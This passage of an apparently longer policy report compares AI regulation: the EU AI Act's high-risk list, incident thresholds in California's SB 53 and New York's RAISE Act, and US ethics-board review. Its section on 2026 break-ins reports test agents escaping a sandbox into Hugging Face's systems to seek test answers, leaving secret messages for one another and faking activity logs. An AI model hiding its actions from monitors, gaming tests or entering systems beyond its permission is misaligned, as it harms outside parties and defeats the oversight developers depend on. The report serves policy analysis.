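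Guidelines might narrow some of the gaps. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the categories, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). Guidelines can resolve a doubt about tenant screening, but they cannot add a ninth area to the Act's list.

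### The bans added in 2026

The legislature did change the bans. In its May review, the Commission concluded that Article 5 did not cover systems that make fake nudes of real people or sexual images of children. The existing bans concerned systems that manipulate or exploit people, and a woman whose photograph someone else altered may never have used the system.

Parliament and the Council were already negotiating the Omnibus, and seven weeks later they adopted it with two new bans. A provider may not market a system intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children, including wholly artificial ones. It also may not market a general system, such as a chatbot, if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

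The bans cover a standalone chatbot even if nobody shares the images it generates. But a man who uses one on his own phone to make a nude image of a colleague is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The provider must try to prevent such images, while the man's own conduct is a matter for national criminal law.

These bans began to apply on December 2, 2026, so the EU had a product rule in force before British ministers had put any regulations to Parliament under the amendment power they had held since April. The Commission had no power to amend Article 5 itself, so the change needed legislation. A widely reported scandal, broad agreement and a suitable bill already under negotiation helped it pass quickly. Legislation can be faster than an amendment power when legislators care about the harm, but few unlisted harms get that much attention.

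### The timetable after the Omnibus

The Omnibus left Annex III unchanged but postponed the related duties by 16 months. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Original bans |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those bans; duty to tell people they are talking to a machine; Article 79 evaluations |
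| December 2, 2026 | Bans on non-consensual intimate images and sexual images of children |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for the uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products; deadline for the review of areas |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Until December 2027, the CV sorter is therefore in nearly the same position as the companion chatbot. Article 82 will also have little to apply to before then, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are not yet in force. A rejected applicant can still rely on the older laws on discrimination and privacy.

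A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a CV sorter in November 2027 can keep selling the same product to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Two employers could then use similar programs, only one of which has to meet an accuracy requirement. The exemption also gives providers a reason to keep an old design, even if a new one would make fewer mistakes.

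The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery to a separate set of rules. To prevent a gap, it requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. Drafters can evidently plan for gaps when they move a product from one list to another, but this is harder for a product that nobody has listed.

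Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changes are mostly cosmetic because they allowed more time without solving the problem. Her objection and the complaint about gaps can both be right, because a list may impose too much on a harmless program for ranking job applicants and nothing useful on a dangerous companion app.

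### Harms without an individual victim

Smuha makes a different criticism in *Beyond the Individual* (2021), published the year the Commission proposed the Act. She distinguishes harm to individuals and groups from societal harm, which damages an interest that a whole society shares, such as democracy or the rule of law. Societal harm is more than the sum of individual losses, and it may leave no individual able to show a loss.

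Suppose two million people ask a general chatbot about the parties in an election, and its slightly slanted answers change the votes of 2% of them. That is 40,000 votes, enough to reverse a result decided by 25,000. No voter could prove that the chatbot changed her mind, and those affected may be happy with their choices. The slanted answers harm everyone who relies on the election being fair, including people who never used the chatbot.

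Annex III partly covers this kind of harm. It lists systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, so a campaign's persuasion program could be high-risk. But the general chatbot's provider intended it to answer questions, and its slant may be accidental. As with American medical devices, the category depends on the intended purpose, even though both systems could affect the public in the same way.

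The tests for adding a use are also geared toward harms to individuals. Article 7 refers to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the Commission would have to describe damage to democracy as damage to people's rights. It often could, because voting is a right, but the necessary evidence is hard to find when each person's loss is tiny. Article 82 also covers "other aspects of public interest protection", but it applies only to high-risk systems.

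Smuha looked to environmental law for remedies, because pollution also harms people who cannot prove their own share of the damage. She proposed public monitoring and rights to information and justice that do not depend on showing individual harm. The Act adopted a little of this in Article 85, which lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they were not harmed. But the complaint must concern a breach of the Act, so it would not help much against a chatbot that complied.

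### The reasons for a closed list

The Commission argues that its test for new uses keeps the list consistent and proportionate. In its view, new technology or public concern does not justify an addition unless the use poses a demonstrable risk comparable to those already listed. This protects companies from having to redesign products whenever news coverage raises alarm, and gives them fair notice of their duties.

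Proportionality is a serious argument because the high-risk duties are expensive. If the Act applied them to every chatbot, a museum whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours would need a risk management system and detailed technical records. The Omnibus acknowledges that compliance had been a heavier burden than expected, even for the uses already listed.

This supports a closed list for duties that companies must meet in advance, but it is a weaker reason to limit Article 82 to high-risk systems. If an authority investigated one companion app, found a real danger and ordered the provider to fix it, the order would put no burden on the museum. The provider could fairly complain that it had followed every rule and still received an order, but the Act already allows that result for the CV sorter, whose provider will have done far more to comply.

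## Thresholds and incident definitions in frontier AI laws

The EU's duties for high-risk AI depend mainly on what a company intends a system to do. Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models, cover only models above a certain scale and require reports only about certain serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. California's frontier AI law was already in force, but state officials concluded that the break-in fell below its reporting threshold.

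### What California requires developers to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties.

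Much of the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
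- evades the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The second is death or bodily injury resulting from unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and the third is death or bodily injury resulting from the developer losing control of a model. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior and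 shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The 50-person threshold therefore does not apply to every report, since one injury is enough if a developer loses control of a model. Lawmakers sometimes overlook this. At an August hearing on the break-ins, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described loss of control as requiring 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, transcript, 2026).

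A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 break-ins. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It defines catastrophic risk the same way as SB 53 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*) and covers the same four kinds of incident (encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The main difference for incident reports is a shorter deadline. Developers will have 72 hours,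 or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 was broader. It covered incidents in which a frontier model acted on its own without a user's request. Such an incident counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass harm. Governor Hochul approved the bill that December on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

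California had dropped similar wording. Its earlier bill, SB 1047, also covered models that acted on their own in a way that increased the risk of mass harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the OpenAI break-in. He is probably right, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in increased the risk of mass harm.

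Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and a California official described it at the hearing as very similar to SB 53. These laws give more offices a role, but an incident too small to report in California will usually be too small to report in New York.

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the kind of harm and sets no minimum number of victims or amount of money. An incident or malfunction counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

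- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where they happened. This duty will apply to few cases until the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to report incidents to the Commission's AI Office since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

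| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, general-purpose models | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Usually over 10<sup>25</sup> operations | No minimum |
| Number of deaths needed | One, if the developer lost control | One, if the developer lost control | One | One |
| Report goes to | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | National authority |
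| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay | 15 days |
| Faster deadline | 24 hours for imminent danger | 24 hours for imminent danger | Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |

### Four named risks and a duty to look for others

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

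Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. A signatory first lists ways its model could endanger public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It examines evidence about its own model and similar ones, including past incidents. It then identifies the risks that come specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely. It must assess and manage those risks as it does the four named ones.

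Suppose a developer learns that thousands of people have stopped seeing their friends since they began confiding in its model. If the Code covered only its four named risks, the developer could ignore this unless the model was manipulating people. The wider duty requires it to consider the effect on public health. But the developer makes the first judgment itself, and it could conclude that the risk does not come specifically from advanced capabilities because weaker chatbots have the same effect.

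Naming the risks also makes it harder for a company to drop one from its own list. OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but as a signatory it must still assess harmful manipulation.

### The 2026 break-ins

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models left the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California's attorney general alleges that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test and accessed five customer datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI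 traced it to its own test.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. Anthropic's representative told the August hearing that the company had found three cases in which its models entered real organizations' systems. Someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by September. Mission Local reports that Meta also disclosed a break-in, and that Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

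None of the public accounts mentions a death or an injury. For the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed at the hearing, SB 53's four kinds of incident give these results:

| Critical safety incident | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights causes death or injury | No known injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no known harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion | Unsupervised intrusions, but no known harm on that scale |
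| Loss of control causes death or injury | Control probably lost, but no known injury | Loss of control arguable, but no known injury |
| Model deceives its developer to get around controls | Evidence of deception; increased catastrophic risk open to dispute | No deception described at the hearing |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing that the OpenAI break-in did not meet the threshold and that the incidents had become known through voluntary disclosure. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the office had received any reports through its SB 53 portal, he did not answer directly, but said it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to get information. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Such contact is different from filing a critical safety incident report.

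The state's conclusion is clearly right for three of the four kinds of incident but more doubtful for the fourth, deception of the developer. According to Mission Local, an independent investigation by the research group METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. KQED reads the law as excluding OpenAI's kind of evaluation, but the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

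SB 53 would still have required a report only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law does not explain how to measure that increase. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to get test answers and harmed nobody. The state could reply that models capable of hiding an attack from their developer might do much more damage next time. Snow gave his view on August 10, before METR published its findings. In September, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, but that does not settle whether the deception was reportable.

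SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it, so some of the Anthropic cases could have been exempt from mandatory reporting even if someone had been hurt. The company's representative said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, and asked whether the computing threshold should be lower.

### How the EU rules apply to the Hugging Face break-in

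The EU rules come closer to covering this incident. It does not clearly meet the Act's definition, since nobody is known to have been hurt and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. If the datasets contained Europeans' personal data, though, the intrusion might have breached EU rules protecting the right to privacy. The Code covers the incident more clearly, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and does not require an injury.

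The Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI could use this exclusion for the unreleased prototype involved in the attack. The exclusion would be harder to use for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named, if that model was already on sale in Europe.

OpenAI may therefore have had to report to the AI Office, but this is arguable. The break-in happened before August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The AI Office does not have to publish the reports it receives, so OpenAI may have filed one that the public has not seen.

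### What a report would have added

An SB 53 report can be very short. Cal OES asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The report is exempt from California's public records law. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

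A reporting duty is more useful when it applies to companies that would otherwise say nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose their break-ins, but KQED points out that nobody in government knew how many similar events other companies had not disclosed. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes SB 53 for providing no systematic way to check compliance, which would leave the state to rely on whistleblowers, journalists and the attorney general's suspicions.

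The attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need an SB 53 report to act. He served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and sued it on November 16 under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Those laws therefore covered the break-in, even if it was too small for SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled it about safety. He is seeking court-ordered changes and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

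OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. It also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

SB 53 also imposes duties that apply even if no one is harmed. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleges that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is true, the state could have a case even though the break-in itself was not reportable.

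### When small harms exceed a catastrophe

SB 53's damage threshold applies to a single incident, so harms spread across several incidents can be large in total and still fall below it. The hypothetical cases below each cover one year.

| Event | Number of incidents | Harm in each | Total harm | Reports required under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unsupervised cyberattack by a frontier model | 1 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 1 |
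| Separate unsupervised break-ins by frontier models | 500 | $3 million | $1.5 billion | 0 |
| Wrong answers from a chatbot about medicine doses | 120 | 1 death | 120 deaths | 0 |

The 500 break-ins cause $400 million more damage than the single attack, but none reaches $1 billion. The comparison assumes that nobody is hurt and that the models do not deceive their developers. SB 53 does not define "single incident", so a lawyer might argue that break-ins with the same cause are one incident. That argument would be hard to make if the break-ins involved different models and victims.

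The deaths, by contrast, go unreported because they did not come from any of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. The chatbot answered when people asked it questions, so its developer had not lost control of it. It also did not help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or do anything that would be murder if a person did it. The deaths would still fall outside the definition if all 120 people had died on the same day after the same faulty update.

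Under the EU definition, each death could count as a serious incident if the chatbot's answer led to it. The break-ins could count if $3 million in losses was serious harm to property, or if the Code's rule on cyberattacks applied. European officials might therefore receive hundreds of reports where California received none. They could notice a pattern before the total grew, but they would also have far more reports to read.

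California has no scheduled process for reconsidering which kinds or sizes of harm SB 53 covers. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", and the law does require California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027. But the department reviews only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Even if it recommended including smaller models, the 500 break-ins would still go unreported.

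### The British and American institutes

Government research institutes could look for patterns like these without waiting for a company to report an incident. Britain and the United States each had an AI Safety Institute, but both countries narrowed their institute's stated purpose in 2025.

When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it planned to study risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to humans losing control of AI. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it toward serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

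In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department wanted the center to be the industry's main government contact for testing AI and to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also wanted the center to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

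These changes probably did not affect how the institutes handled the break-ins, because cybersecurity remained a priority for both. OpenAI told the California hearing that it had begun sharing lessons about safer testing with the institutes. The loss is greater for harms such as the chatbot's wrong medical advice, which falls outside both institutes' stated priorities. Either institute could have studied such a problem and warned other officials, though neither had the power to order a company to fix it.

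The narrowing also brought the institutes' priorities closer to the state laws, which cover weapons and cyberattacks too.

### The case for high thresholds

An office that receives thousands of minor reports may overlook an urgent one, which is a good reason not to require a report every time an agent does something odd. OpenAI told the hearing that its outside investigators were helping it go through billions of agent actions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) treats the sorting of incident information as one of the important choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

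The volume of reports is a much weaker reason to leave out confirmed break-ins. Anthropic found three in about 141,000 logs. Even if OpenAI had reported all of the 80-plus incidents in the attorney general's complaint, a small team at Cal OES could have read them. A rule covering only cases where a model entered an outsider's systems without permission would probably have produced even fewer reports.

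Thresholds also limit the burden on companies. SB 53's findings mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and an early California Assembly analysis says the bill takes a "light-touch approach". But the threshold for model size already excludes most small companies, whatever the law counts as an incident. OpenAI also had to investigate the break-in anyway, and writing a few sentences for Cal OES adds little to that work. The burden would be heavier if the state demanded a full technical account within days, while engineers were still trying to contain the problem.

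OpenAI had opposed SB 53, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. But in August 2026 the company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

A threshold based on harm is a poor way to protect confidential information, though confidentiality is another argument made for setting the threshold high. A report about a break-in might reveal trade secrets or a weakness that other attackers could use, and government systems are not always secure. Shortly before the August hearing, a cyberattack forced a California city to shut down its computers, including its 911 systems. But a report on a small incident can be just as sensitive as one on a disaster. SB 53 protects secrets more directly, for example by exempting reports from public records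 requests and keeping them short.

High thresholds also conflict with one of the law's main purposes. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence needed for future regulation, and Singer and colleagues describe it similarly. But for most kinds of incident, the state is entitled to that evidence only after someone has been hurt. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and California was able to learn from it because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to make it public.

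A lower threshold could still discourage companies from looking for problems, because they can report only what they find. Anthropic discovered its break-ins by searching old logs, which no incident threshold required it to do. If every discovery might lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers may advise against more searches. The present system has a similar flaw, since OpenAI's disclosures led to a subpoena and a lawsuit that a competitor that disclosed less might have avoided.

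## Research ethics boards and harms to people outside the study

Research ethics boards review projects before they begin, whereas most reports under frontier AI laws come after something has gone wrong. In the United States, a university cannot start a federally funded drug trial until an institutional review board (IRB) approves it, so a board could in principle spot a dangerous AI project before anyone finishes building it. But much of the harm that AI research might do falls on people outside the study. The federal rules direct IRBs not to consider some harms, whereas other oversight bodies' mandates omit certain harms without explicitly excluding them.

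### What a board reviews

In 1974 Congress required review boards at institutions seeking Public Health Service money for research on people, though many American hospitals and universities already had them. The same law created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects to study the boards, and its report *Institutional Review Boards* (1978) proposed much of the present system.

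A board can approve a study, require changes, refuse it, or suspend it if it causes unexpected serious harm. A university may reject a study that its board approved, but it may not approve a covered study that the board refused. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* lists what the board must find before it approves a study. For example, the researchers must select subjects fairly and seek informed consent where the rules require it. The risks to subjects must also be reasonable compared with the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

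The federal rules on research ethics boards, known as the Common Rule, apply to federally funded research, and similar rules apply to studies that support an application to the FDA. The federal health department once proposed covering all research on people at any institution that received its money for such research. It dropped the idea after many objections, and after its general counsel advised that the National Research Act of 1974 gave no clear mandate for it (HHS 1981). A company that trains a chatbot with its own money therefore usually has no federal duty to consult an ethics board.

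A "human subject" is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates. If a patient in a drug trial injures a stranger because of the drug's side effects, the patient is a subject but the stranger is not.

Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), the paragraph on weighing risks, a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for. The rule gives effects on public policy as an example.

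### Where review of an AI project stops

Suppose a university team with a federal grant uses 200,000 old hospital records to train a program that predicts which patients need extra nursing care. The team has no direct measure of need, so it trains the program to predict what each patient's care will cost. Patients who could rarely afford a doctor have low past costs, so the program underestimates how much care they need.

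*AI and the "downstream" risks of research*, a 2022 blog post by the head of PRIM&R, an association for research ethics professionals, describes a program that many American hospitals and insurers used. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that the program gave Black patients less care because it treated past spending as a measure of need.

*IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) explains how the rules apply to such projects. It comes from SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting people in research. The university must first decide whether the project is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The hospital collected its records to treat patients, so that collection was not research. But the team wants to build a tool for other patients, and SACHRP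 considers that research, much like developing a diagnostic test.

The university must then decide whether the project has human subjects. If the hospital removed names and other identifying details before it shared the records, the patients are not subjects and review stops. SACHRP warns that removing these details protects patients less than it used to, because researchers can combine datasets and identify people again.

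Some boards also decline to review a study because of the word "about" in the definition of a human subject. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that boards such as the one at Stanford, their own university, treat a study of an algorithm as not being about people. SACHRP rejects this reading.

A project that reuses records identifying patients may still be exempt if the information is publicly available, if researchers record it in a way that does not readily reveal identities, or if the health privacy law HIPAA already protects it.

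SACHRP expects boards to class most non-exempt projects as minimal risk, which allows one experienced member to review them. It also expects boards to waive consent for these projects because the researchers could not practicably ask everyone. The reviewer would check privacy and the fair selection of subjects. The people in the old records face little danger, but the program will rank some future patients too low. According to SACHRP, most boards would read the long-range rule as preventing them from protecting groups against this kind of bias.

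| Version of the project | Where review stops |
|---|---|
| A company pays for it and does not need FDA approval | The federal rules do not apply |
| The university team receives records without identifying details | There are no human subjects |
| The team receives identifiable records that HIPAA protects | The project is exempt |
| The team receives identifiable records and no exemption applies | The board checks privacy and selection, but not harm to future patients |

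The board may still count the good the program could do, because the rule lets it consider the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It could therefore credit the team for helping next year's patients, but could not hold it against the team if the program neglected some of them. Both PRIM&R and SACHRP object to this imbalance.

Another office might deal with the harm later. The FDA could examine the program if a company sold it as a medical device, and a civil rights office could investigate if it disadvantaged Black patients. But by then the team would have built the program around cost, and hospitals might already be relying on it.

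### The reasons for the limit

The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects proposed the limit in 1978, but suggested that a study's long-range effects might matter to a university deciding whether to allow it, and that the board could advise the university about them. The present rule leaves this out, so boards have no express permission to give such advice, although a university can still refuse a study because of its likely effect on society.

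The commission did not explain why it wanted the limit. Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues compared research ethics rules in 22 countries for the journal *Science* in 2024. They write that the limit's stated purpose is to stop worries about distant effects from blocking beneficial research. It may also protect subjects, they write, since a board cannot excuse harm to them by pointing to large benefits for society.

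The rule's example of public policy suggests that the limit also serves to prevent political vetoes. Suppose a doctor wants to test whether prescribing heroin helps addicts for whom other treatments have failed. A board member who opposes the idea could vote against a careful, safe trial because good results might persuade legislators to allow the treatment. Neither the commission's comment on the limit nor the health department's response to public comments mentions this danger, but it is sensible to guard against it because a board is poorly placed to decide which policies the public should get evidence about.

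Boards may also lack the competence to predict social effects. In 1981 HHS dropped a proposal that boards judge whether a study's scientific methods were appropriate. Many people had objected that boards lacked the expertise, and some feared for academic freedom. The objection about expertise applies at least as strongly to forecasting what society will do with a discovery. A few commenters asked HHS to delete the long-range limit because they found it unclear, while a few others supported the limit.

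Rothstein and colleagues have similar doubts about the boards' competence today. They note that many members may know little about problems such as unequal access to health care, and that the extra work could be a substantial burden.

Of the 22 countries surveyed, eight require boards to consider effects on society, 13 permit it, and only the United States forbids it. The survey is limited evidence against the American rule because it covered biomedical research and inferred permission in ten countries from the lack of any prohibition. In most of the countries, nobody knows how often boards consider such effects or whether doing so changes anything.

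### Protecting people who are not subjects

Research can also directly harm people outside the study. In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors observed Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. From 1975 the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease from the men, according to SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022).

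The committee recommended that boards identify and try to reduce any risks to people outside a study that exceed the ordinary risks of daily life. It pointed out that the regulations do not prohibit this and that many boards already do it. Boards would consider how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is, and how directly the research would cause it.

SACHRP took the worry about overreach seriously. Boards already handle extra matters such as financial conflicts of interest, and researchers complain of "mission creep". The committee therefore wanted boards to rely where possible on other specialists, such as radiation safety committees, and kept the long-range rule as a "useful boundary".

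Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. The study could stigmatize these families, and a board should consider that. The results might also lead the authorities to watch such families more closely, but a board should not consider this because it depends on later decisions by other people.

This distinction is less helpful for AI, because the worst harm often comes when someone else uses the finished program. PRIM&R mentions a 2017 study that claimed to recognize people's sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Under SACHRP's test, a board could probably consider whether publishing the study would stigmatize gay people, but probably not whether a repressive government would use the method to find and arrest them. The same limit applies to the hospital patients, since the program harms them only after a hospital adopts it.

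The recommendation also does little about projects with no human subjects, because these never need a board's approval. SACHRP acknowledged this and made sponsors, institutions, researchers and journal editors, among others, responsible for preventing harm to groups. With so many parties responsible, each may leave the problem to the others, as in Buzbee's regulatory commons.

In October 2022 SACHRP went further in its advice on AI, recommending formal guidance to make sure that the health department considers likely benefits and harms to groups when it funds AI research. The department does not have to follow the committee's advice. Its Office for Human Research Protections later held a workshop on the challenges of applying the Common Rule to AI and summarized it in *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024). The long-range limit was still in force in July 2026, at least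 in the Justice Department's version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations.

### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University had already begun to review AI projects at the funding stage. In a Q&A with the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein traces the idea to an email from the philosopher Debra Satz about an unsuccessful grant application. She had remarked that IRBs focused on risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Bernstein, Satz and colleagues set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020.

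The ESR has no legal power over research. Its influence comes from an agreement with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review. The institute makes the final decision on funding. Bernstein and colleagues argue that this does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers who dislike the process can look for money elsewhere. For the same reason, the ESR cannot stop a dangerous project that has another sponsor.

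Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, describing the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also explain how they will reduce those risks. Early applicants often just argued that the harm was unlikely, so the organizers began to require specific plans.

The institute first chooses, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund. At least two professors on the ESR panel then read each one, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. One usually knows the field, while the other brings a perspective from another field, such as philosophy or anthropology. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond, continuing the exchange until it is ready to make a recommendation.

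One of the larger projects aimed to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, which students the data would represent, and whether a program meant to keep students enrolled would focus on those least likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups, and consult experts on educational equity, and the panel approved the project. An IRB could have examined risks to students in the trials, but the long-range rule would probably have kept it from considering teachers' jobs.

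### The first 41 proposals

In its first year, the ESR reviewed six large projects and 35 small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported all 41. This may mean that the discussions worked, or that the panel was too lenient. At least one panel member had wanted to veto several projects.

Bernstein and colleagues counted the concerns in the 35 small projects. The panel's column covers only risks that the researchers had not already mentioned.

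| Concern | Projects where researchers raised it | Projects where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Data or participants that do not represent everyone | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel found new risks in 26 of the 35 projects, most often harm to particular groups. This is good evidence that outsiders notice risks that researchers miss. The table also shows some duplication, because the panel and the researchers both spent time on problems that an IRB already covers.

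The organizers then surveyed the lead researchers on the small projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, although 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if they had to.

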